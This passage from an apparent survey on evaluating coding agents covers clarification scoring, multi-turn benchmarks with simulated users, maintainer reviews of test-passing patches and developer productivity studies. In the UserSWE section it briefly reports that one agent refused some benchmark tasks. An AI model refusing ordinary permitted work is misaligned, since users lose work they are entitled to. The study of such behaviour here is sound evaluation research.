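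*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that applies a similar rule. Before each action, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request and asks for clarification if the rating reaches a fixed threshold. If the rating were the true chance of a wrong guess, the right threshold in the example would be 0.11 for a 3-minute question and 0.56 for a 15-minute one, so a single threshold can't suit both.

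Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask questions by giving it 0.3 points for each question that matched a blocker and deducting 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. Counting only these points, the model gains on average by asking a question that has more than a 25% chance of matching a blocker. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on.

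A three-arm test that reports only resolve rates treats questions as free. An evaluator can correct this by adding up the developer's time:

total cost = failed tasks × L + questions asked × c

At 3 minutes per question, the small model in *Asking What Matters* would save the developer about 6 minutes per task compared with GPT-5.

### Missing details that make the test unfair

Some requests omit details that no engineer would think to ask about. For example, the hidden tests might require a blank line at the end of the exported file when neither the request nor the code hints at it. An agent that doesn't ask about this hasn't shown poor judgment. HiL-Bench excludes such cases by requiring every blocker to arise naturally from the task. It also excludes details that an experienced developer could guess, such as a common default port. An evaluator could give the shortened request and the repository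 to several engineers who haven't seen the full version, and test the agent on a missing detail only if some of them ask about it.

SWE-Clar reduces the problem by telling agents to ask how the client will run the software and what its inputs and outputs should be. The tests depend on these details, and an agent that wasn't told to ask might reasonably choose its own.

The opposite problem arises when a request judged complete is missing information. *Ambig-SWE* counted every question about an original issue as unnecessary because human annotators had judged those issues sufficiently specified. Some of them still omit details that the hidden tests require, such as the function name in the pylint task. An agent would be right to ask for that name, but this scoring would count the question as a mistake. Some of Sonnet 4's "needless" questions may have been justified for this reason. Before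 penalizing a question, the evaluator should check whether the hidden tests depend on the answer and, if they do, add the missing detail to the request.

The simulated user can also cause a run to fail. In the failed SWE-Interact runs that Raghavendra and colleagues examined, about 12% of the causes identified were requirements that the simulated user never stated. The evaluator should correct the simulated user and rerun those tasks. Another 14% were the agent's responsibility, because it misunderstood a requirement or made a bad assumption instead of asking.

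A wrong reply from the simulated client can mislead an agent that asked the right question. In SWE-Clar, a second model reviewed the client's replies before the agent saw them. It sent back 561 of 4,418 for revision, and 46% of those, or about 6% of all replies, changed from wrong to right.

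## Running multi-turn sessions with a simulated user

Besides answering an agent's questions, developers review its work, request corrections, add requirements they forgot to mention at first and sometimes point the agent in the wrong direction. Testing how an agent handles this requires a user who responds throughout the session. Recruiting developers for hundreds of long sessions is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually have a model simulate the user. The score then depends on that model as well as on the agent.

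### What the user knows, says and sees

Four benchmarks from 2026 set up the user differently. SWE-Together is by Wu and colleagues at Meta, and UserSWE is by a different Wu and colleagues at Tencent.

| Benchmark | What the user knows | How it chooses its next message | What it sees of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Interact | The complete original request | Reviews the work and raises one problem at a time | All files and changes |
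| SWE-Together | What the original developer asked for, and at what points | Speaks only when the agent's progress calls for it | A summary of the latest turn and its code changes |
| UserSWE | Prepared descriptions of the symptom and guesses at the cause | Answers questions first, then raises the most serious remaining problem | The agent's reply and the results of the hidden tests |
| SWE-DIVE | The request and the reference solution | Picks the next correction or subtask | The agent's reply and its code changes |

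A simulated user that knows the solution can correct the agent reliably but may also give the fix away. In one SWE-DIVE session that Brehme describes, the user noticed that the agent had put code in the wrong file. A person who had only reported the bug probably couldn't have pointed this out. To limit the risk of giving away the fix, SWE-DIVE has a second model check each of the user's messages before the agent sees it. The Tencent team used the gold patch to prepare its simulated user's material, then checked that the material contained no names that the patch introduces.

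The timing of the user's messages also matters. If the user states every requirement as soon as the agent asks, the session differs little from a one-shot task. SWE-Interact's user accepts almost any reasonable plan and adds most requirements only after seeing code. SWE-Together's user stays silent by default, but after each of the agent's turns it may ask a question, redirect the agent or add a requirement.

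Access to the files lets the simulated user check what the agent says about its work, although SWE-Interact's user can't run tests or edit anything. SWE-Together's user can't interrupt the agent during a turn. It also can't see what a program looks like on screen, so the benchmark can't test how an agent handles complaints about page layout.

The evaluator also has to decide when the session ends. In SWE-Interact, the simulated user continues until it has given the agent every requirement, but the agent can submit earlier. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted after the first correction, so it missed the remaining requirements. In UserSWE, the session ends when the hidden tests pass or the turns run out. The agent can therefore infer from another user message that its last attempt failed, even if a real developer might not have noticed the failure. SWE-Interact's user doesn't see the test results and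 can approve work that fails.

### Fixed sequences of requests

A multi-turn test can also run without a simulated user. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, wrote 36 problems, each with three to eight specifications (196 in total) that the agent receives in a fixed order. The agent builds a program from the first specification and extends its own code to meet each later one. At each stage it gets only its existing code and the new specification, not the earlier conversation.

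In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and later versions add matching by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate can add to them.

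GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages (29 of 196). That rate includes tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for newly requested features at 28.1% of the stages (55), which means that at 26 stages it met the new requirements but failed an older one. No model passed every stage of any problem.

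Orlanski and colleagues also measure how far complexity piles up in a few large functions, which makes code harder to extend:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

A function's complexity is the number of independent paths through it. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, or 200 in total, so erosion is 50%.

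Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-maintained repositories. Instructions to avoid common bad patterns cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A one-shot test can't measure rising erosion because the agent never has to build on its own earlier decisions.

With a fixed sequence of messages, every agent gets the same ones, and there is no simulated user to make mistakes. This suits a test of how well an agent extends software as the requirements grow. But nobody answers the agent's questions or points out its errors. Replaying a real developer's messages wouldn't solve this, because a new agent may take a different path. A message such as "undo the change to the README" makes no sense if the agent never touched that file.

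### SWE-Interact: requirements that emerge during review

Raghavendra and colleagues modeled their simulated user on the expert nitpicker from the SWE-chat collection. In one task, the user wants a library catalog to match imported authors by external identifiers as well as by name and date, and gives a rough order of priority. GPT-5.5's first plan covered 96 of 100 points on a checklist drawn from the full request, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's covered 19. The user's later corrections concern visible details, such as the exact name of a function.

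All five models scored lower than on the one-shot versions of the same 75 tasks, and the sessions cost two to four times as much where the researchers report costs:

| Model | One-shot | Multi-turn | Change in points | Cost per run, one-shot | Cost per run, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | −24.0 | $5.09 | $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | −23.3 | $2.78 | $9.84 |
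| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | −12.0 | $2.55 | $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | −10.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | −2.5 | $2.96 | $6.10 |

Each model ran the one-shot tasks once and the multi-turn tasks twice. The drops for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are much larger than chance would produce with 75 tasks, but the drop for Sonnet 4.6 is not. The strongest models dropped the most, so Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 4.6 shrank from 29 points on the one-shot tasks to 8 on the multi-turn tasks.

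The agents usually found out what the user wanted. By the end of a session, the code of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed over 90% of the goals on average, according to a model that checked it against the list. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs, with more than one label allowed per run. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. The rest were misunderstandings, requirements the user never stated, and regressions (new changes that broke working code).

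In one run with a forgotten requirement, the agent was working on Kombu, a messaging library. The user wanted a program to be notified whenever it lost its place as the active consumer of a message queue, and later asked for a way to promote a different program by hand. The agent added manual promotion, but its code didn't notify the program being replaced. A one-shot request would have listed both requirements together.

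Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how much code the agents rewrote along the way:

rework = (lines changed in all revisions − lines changed in the final patch) / lines changed in the final patch

If an agent changes 300 lines in its first version and 200 in later revisions, and the final patch differs from the original code by 250 lines, its rework is (500 − 250) / 250 = 1. This means the user had to review one extra changed line for every line in the final patch. Opus 4.8 had by far the least rework of the five models.

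### SWE-Together: sessions rebuilt from real ones

The Meta team started with 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. It kept those with several user messages, real code changes and a public repository. It then dropped any whose main result depended on something outside the code, such as a live service or private credentials. An agent rebuilt the remaining sessions as tasks, and 109 remained at the end, about 1% of the original sessions. The developers' requests are real, but the selection favors work with a clear goal and a result that can be checked locally.

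For each task, the simulated user has a list of what the original developer wanted and the circumstances in which they spoke up. After the session, a judging model compares the agent's code with a weighted list of goals that the team fixed before any agent ran. A run counts as solved if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1. The team also counts how often the user had to correct the agent:

user correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × hints that something may be wrong

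Seven models ran twice on every task in the same harness:

| Model | Runs solved | Tasks solved in both runs | User correction per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

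User correction fell as the number of runs solved rose (correlation −0.92), and Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less steering. But the two measures overlap, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. User correction is more useful as an estimate of the developer's effort. MiniMax-2.7 needed 57% more correction than Opus 4.8 and still solved far fewer tasks.

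The code from the original sessions passed on only about 78% of the 93 tasks for which the team could extract it. About 35% of the goals it missed were about how the agent worked, such as finding the cause before editing or explaining a change to the user, which can't be judged from a patch. Opus 4.8's 63% is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks, and evaluators who use this scoring should judge such goals from the transcript.

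### UserSWE: a score that depends on the number of turns

UserSWE has 50 tasks with one bug and 22 with two related bugs. In the two-bug tasks, the user mentions the second bug only after the agent has fixed the first. The Tencent team varies how the user describes a bug from turn to turn, following patterns in real sessions. The user may describe the symptom clearly or vaguely, and may suggest the right cause, a wrong one or none. The team draws the sequence of these variations for each task in advance, so every agent gets the same sequence.

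In one task, the user complains that a generated date can't be saved as JSON and suggests an option that returns the date as text. The agent adds the option with a fixed date format. The user then says the format has to be selectable, and the agent makes it selectable. In the third message, the user reports that calls using the argument `pattern` still fail. The agent adds the argument and the tests pass. It could have found the name earlier, because the repository already used it elsewhere.

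To reward agents that need fewer turns, the benchmark scores each task as

score = (K + 1 − k) / K if all tests pass, and 0 otherwise

where K is the number of turns allowed and k the number used. K is 5 for tasks with one bug and 8 for tasks with two. With K = 5, success at turn 1 scores 1, at turn 2 it scores 0.8, and at turn 5 it scores 0.2.

This formula weights early solutions heavily. With K = 5, an agent that solves 60% of tasks at turn 1 and none later scores 0.60, while one that solves 80%, all at turn 3, scores 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48. A developer who doesn't mind sending two more messages would probably prefer the second agent.

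A turn in which the agent doesn't edit any code costs half a turn, so asking a question lowers the score:

| What the agent does, with K = 5 | Turns counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly and solves the task | 1 | 1.0 |
| Asks a question, then solves the task | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Guesses wrongly, then solves the task after a correction | 2 | 0.8 |

If *g* is the chance of guessing correctly, guessing scores *g* + 0.8(1 − *g*) on average, which is less than the 0.9 for asking whenever *g* is below 50%. This threshold is the same for any K, because a question always lowers the score half as much as a wrong attempt. In the earlier time-zone example, a question took 3 minutes, a wrong guess wasted 30 and the developer could answer 90% of the time. Asking was worthwhile unless the agent had more than an 89% chance of guessing right, since 0.9 × 11% × 30 minutes is about 3 minutes. An agent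 tuned to UserSWE's score would therefore guess when its chance of being right was between 50% and 89%, although that developer would rather answer a question.

Here are the results for five of the eleven agents:

| Agent | Solved by turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 | By turn 5 | By turn 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
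| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 58.3% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 55.6% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 51.4% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

Fable leads after one turn, Opus 5 after two, and GPT-6-Astra after eight. The final margins are small, but after one turn Fable had solved 23 tasks and GPT-6-Astra had solved 9. No agent could have solved more than 50 of the 72 tasks (69%) in one turn, because the other 22 require at least two. Fable refused some tasks, which count as failures.

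An evaluator who publishes only the final score favors eventual success over speed without saying so. Publishing the percentages for each turn takes one extra line per agent and lets readers decide how to weigh speed against eventual success.

### Whether the simulated user behaves like a developer

The Meta team tested its simulated user by showing four people pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asking which user was real. In 312 judgments, they picked the simulated user 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). That interval includes the 50% expected from random guessing, so they couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The interval seems to treat all the judgments as independent, but they covered only 156 pairs, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

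A simulated user can seem real to a reader and still change how often the agent succeeds. The simulated user in SWE-Together, for example, conveyed only 71% to 74% of what the original developers had asked for, weighted by importance. The agent may already have done some of the omitted work without being told, but the judging model may have marked it down for other requests it never received. The percentage was similar for all seven agents, so the omissions probably affected the ranking less than the absolute scores.

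The simulated user's manner affects agents differently. On UserSWE's 50 one-bug tasks, the Tencent team compared its user, whose manner changes, with one who always described the symptom clearly and suggested the right cause. GPT-6-Astra scored 0.656 with the clear user and 0.580 with the changing one. Opus 5 dropped less, from 0.688 to 0.668, and Kimi-K3 rose from 0.428 to 0.470. Real developers seldom behave like the clear user for long. In the sessions the team studied, only 0.72% stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row on the same issue.

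Changing the model that plays the user can also change which agent scores highest. When Opus 4.7 played the user in SWE-Interact, the GPT-5.5 agent scored 25.3% and the Opus 4.8 agent scored 22.7%. When GPT-5.5 played the user, the GPT-5.5 agent scored 24.0% and the Opus 4.8 agent scored 30.7%. With only 75 tasks, these score differences could be due to chance, but the two users clearly behaved differently. When the agent was Opus 4.8, the GPT-5.5 user ran about 90 commands per session to inspect the agent's files, compared with 19 for the Opus 4.7 user, and exchanged more messages with the agent.

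A second model can catch some of the simulated user's errors before they reach the agent. In UserSWE, one model judges the agent's work and writes the user's next message, and a model from another company can rewrite both. It did so in 40.9% of turns. In one case, the first model had included details of the evaluation in the message, and the reviewer replaced them with a complaint that a saved name still contained "Mr." GPT-5.6-Sol rewrote 62.4% of what it reviewed, and Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. Since each reviewed the other's work, we can't tell whether Opus 5 made more mistakes or GPT-5.6-Sol was stricter.

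The most direct test is to replace the simulated user with people and see whether the agent's success rate changes. Two groups have done this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order or changing a flight.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people in four countries play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50%. With participants from the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%.

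The average difference is fairly small, but the differences are larger when the tasks are grouped by difficulty. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of them. Chance probably explains part of this pattern, because the researchers grouped the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times in a row can still have a true success rate well above zero on that task.

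The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people. Human customers more often misread the instructions or carried out only part of them. A developer who relied on the simulated failures would therefore work mostly on the agent's own mistakes and overlook its difficulty with confused users.

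*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose models made the task easier when they simulated the user, and with some of them the agent's success rate reached 77.8%. The simulated users volunteered more information than people did and were more polite. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

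More capable models weren't reliably more realistic as simulated users. Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings, which made one simulated user more human in some respects but less realistic overall. They warn that their results may not apply to coding. Their participants were also playing a role, whereas developers work on their own code and have to live with the result. SWE-Interact's simulated user is deliberately terse and demanding, so it may well make a test harder than real use.

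Zhou and colleagues suggest running most sessions with a simulated user and having people complete a smaller set that includes both easy and hard tasks. The evaluator then reports whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with the simulated user. For a coding test, the people should be developers who know the kind of project involved.

### What can explain a gap between one-shot and multi-turn scores

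Models have had trouble with requests that are revealed gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into small pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. All 15 models did worse than with the complete instructions, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score on Python programming fell from 96.6% to 72.6%. These were chat models from 2024 and 2025 without an agent's tools, so the size of the effect may be different for current coding agents.

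The study's method is still useful because it included a control. Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which might lose information, so Laban and Hayashi also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list. Scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so almost all of the fall came from spreading the information over several messages.

The models could often still solve the tasks, but less consistently. Over ten runs per task, scores near the top of the range fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then stick to them. When the user repeated all the information at the end, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, about halfway to the 93.0% it achieved with the complete instruction.

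Later work suggests that the gap isn't a fixed limit. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to models misreading what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained small models to behave in a conversation as they would if given the full request at once. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their one-shot performance.

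SWE-Interact has no control like the list of pieces, but one of its experiments helps explain the fall in scores. Raghavendra and colleagues replaced their demanding reviewer with a neutral user who states the requirements when the agent asks. In their published example, this user gives a long specification in its first message. The results below are for sessions with Opus 4.7 as the reviewer, so they differ slightly from the averages above:

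| Condition | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full request, no user | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| Neutral user | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Reviewer who adds requirements gradually | 22.7% | 25.3% |

Opus 4.8 lost 21 of the 28 points even with the neutral user, so the reviewer's habit of holding back requirements and correcting details one by one can explain only a small part of the fall. The neutral user may have left out details when rephrasing the request. Agents in both kinds of session also had to write a plan, commit each version and communicate through a special tool, none of which the one-shot tasks required. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

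Another possible cause, though probably not the main one, is that the user never stated some of the requirements. About 12% of the failure labels are of this kind. If 12% of Opus 4.8's 110 failed sessions would have passed with every requirement stated, its score would rise from 26.7% to about 35%, still well below 50.7%. This estimate is rough because a failed session can have several causes and the labels cover all five models, not just Opus 4.8.

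Raghavendra and colleagues picked tasks with complex, layered requirements because these suit a long conversation. The same agents would probably lose less performance on simple bug fixes, where there is little to reveal gradually or forget.

To find out what causes a gap, an evaluator can add two conditions to the usual pair:

1. **Everything at once.** After a session, collect what the user said and give it to a fresh agent as a single request, edited so that it doesn't refer to the first agent's work. If this agent also fails, the user probably left something out or stated it badly. If it passes where the first agent failed, the conversation itself is the likelier cause.
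2. **A final reminder.** At the end of a failed session, have the user repeat every requirement and allow one more attempt. A pass suggests that the agent had lost track of something it was able to do. The extra attempt alone can also help, so other failed sessions should get another attempt without the reminder.

In UserSWE, scores rose with more turns; GPT-6-Astra's went from 12.5% after one to 81.9% after eight. But the first message left out information that later ones supplied, the simulated user chose those later messages by looking at the hidden tests, and the agent had several attempts. The rise therefore doesn't show that conversation helps an agent that already has a complete request. To separate the effect of the user's information from that of extra attempts, an evaluator could run the same tasks with a simulated user who says only that the problem is still there.

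## Comparing test scores with results in real projects

A benchmark can measure how network access, tools or a simulated user changes a coding agent's score, but it can't show whether the score predicts how useful the agent is. Showing that requires evidence from real projects, which researchers have gathered in three main ways.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Project maintainers review code that passed the tests | Whether the code meets the standards of the people who would look after it | Whether the agent saves time, or how well it responds to feedback |
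| Developers do tasks with AI randomly allowed or forbidden | How much AI changes the time a task takes | The effect on developers and tasks that stay out of the trial |
| Researchers follow output in a company or on GitHub as people adopt AI | Whether the amount of finished work changes over months | How valuable the work is and, usually, exactly how much of the change is due to AI |

### Maintainers' verdicts on passing code

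To review SWE-bench Verified patches, METR recruited two active maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 296 patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded them to private copies of the projects and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

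The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original developers' gold patches under the same conditions. They accepted 68%, although the projects had merged all of them years earlier. On average they rated the gold patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many rejections probably concerned finishing touches. METR adjusts for this strictness by dividing the agents' merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%.

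Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 gold patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error ranges don't include. The agent in the example could therefore have an adjusted rate from 42% to 62%.

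Some rejected patches were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

The difference is larger when METR converts the results into a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when its work was graded by the tests and 8 minutes when it was graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

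METR warns that these results don't show a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their patches after review. It expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The conditions also weren't entirely realistic, since maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks and might have recognized some of the gold patches. METR also asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. Newer models may do better, so the finding that half the patches were unacceptable shouldn't be applied to current scores.

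### Benchmarks that apply maintainers' standards

Having maintainers review every new model's patches would be slow, so the company Cognition had them write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for correctness, code quality and scope. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails one.

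Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there can't detect the problem. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and a language model reviews the style.

In one C++ task, the agent has to write a helper function that prints warnings and then use it throughout the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the helper and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. The patch failed because the maintainer had made this a blocker, but a test that only compares the printed text would have passed it.

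A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is

score = weight of the criteria it meets / weight of all criteria

An average score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of patches were mergeable. If the patches that cleared every blocker scored 0.8 on average, about 56% of all patches must have cleared them.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. These are the results for five of the eight models in Cognition's comparison:

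| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and SWE-2 is its own model. However, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth in the new version. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes the criteria harder for outsiders to check. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro in grading accuracy, based on Cognition's own analysis. They describe this in one place as fewer false passes and in another as fewer false passes and false failures.

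Lu and colleagues state that maintainers would approve any patch that meets their criteria. METR's review gives some reason to doubt this, since the maintainers who took part rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had merged. Cognition could test the claim by having a second maintainer from each project review a sample of passing patches without seeing the scores.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works autonomously on a single issue, so FrontierCode, like METR's review, doesn't measure how well the agent would respond to a reviewer's comments.

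### Trials with working developers

Getting acceptable code from an agent may still take longer than writing it by hand. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to save time.

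That result is for tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true speedup.

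The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Suppose AI would save a developer 10% of the time on eight tasks and 90% on two others. The average saving is 26%, but if the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

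Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long the original task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The quality of the work also sometimes differed, for example in how many tests the developer wrote, so time alone wasn't always enough to compare results.

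METR is considering other designs, such as shorter and more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

These trials compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't show whether a higher-scoring agent saves more time than a lower-scoring one. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning one of two agents to each task. Developers would have less reason to refuse, because they would never have to work without AI.

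### Output inside a company

Company records avoid the recruitment problem because they cover everyone's ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

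Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises by a factor of 1.5 and those coworkers' output rises by a factor of 1.2, the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

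The main estimate is a factor of 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and some of it may also be due to AI, for example through automated code review. The company didn't assign AI at random, and the most productive developers may have used it more. Estimates of the effect of adopting AI varied with the statistical method, so the effect's direction is better established than its size.

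The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the company's target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of developers reviewing code rose much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

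The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how much the added code accomplishes.

In other companies, the baseline may already include AI tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers Microsoft's introduction of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Microsoft's engineers already had other versions of Copilot, so the study can measure only what the command-line agents added. The researchers ended data collection in spring 2026, before Microsoft began moving most engineers off Claude Code. Otherwise, the company's decision would have looked like a change in the engineers' preferences.

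### From written code to released software

Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to proportionally more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. The study matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same period would have been a poor comparison because many were already using AI privately.

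The estimated effect of using automatic code completion and both interactive and autonomous agents shrinks at each stage of production:

| Output per developer | Change after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. A simple version with equal weights is

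Y = (0.5 × X^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ = −3. Starting from X = H = 1, doubling X with H fixed raises Y by 21%, and even unlimited X would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but human effort limits the gain for any weights when σ is below 1.

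The researchers also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't cover software that companies build for internal use, which doesn't need to find customers.

An agent could therefore make writing code much faster but have only a small effect on releases. A coding benchmark may still accurately measure the agent's ability to write code, but its score provides little information about the review and release work that people still have to do.

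### Whether higher scores lead to more merged work

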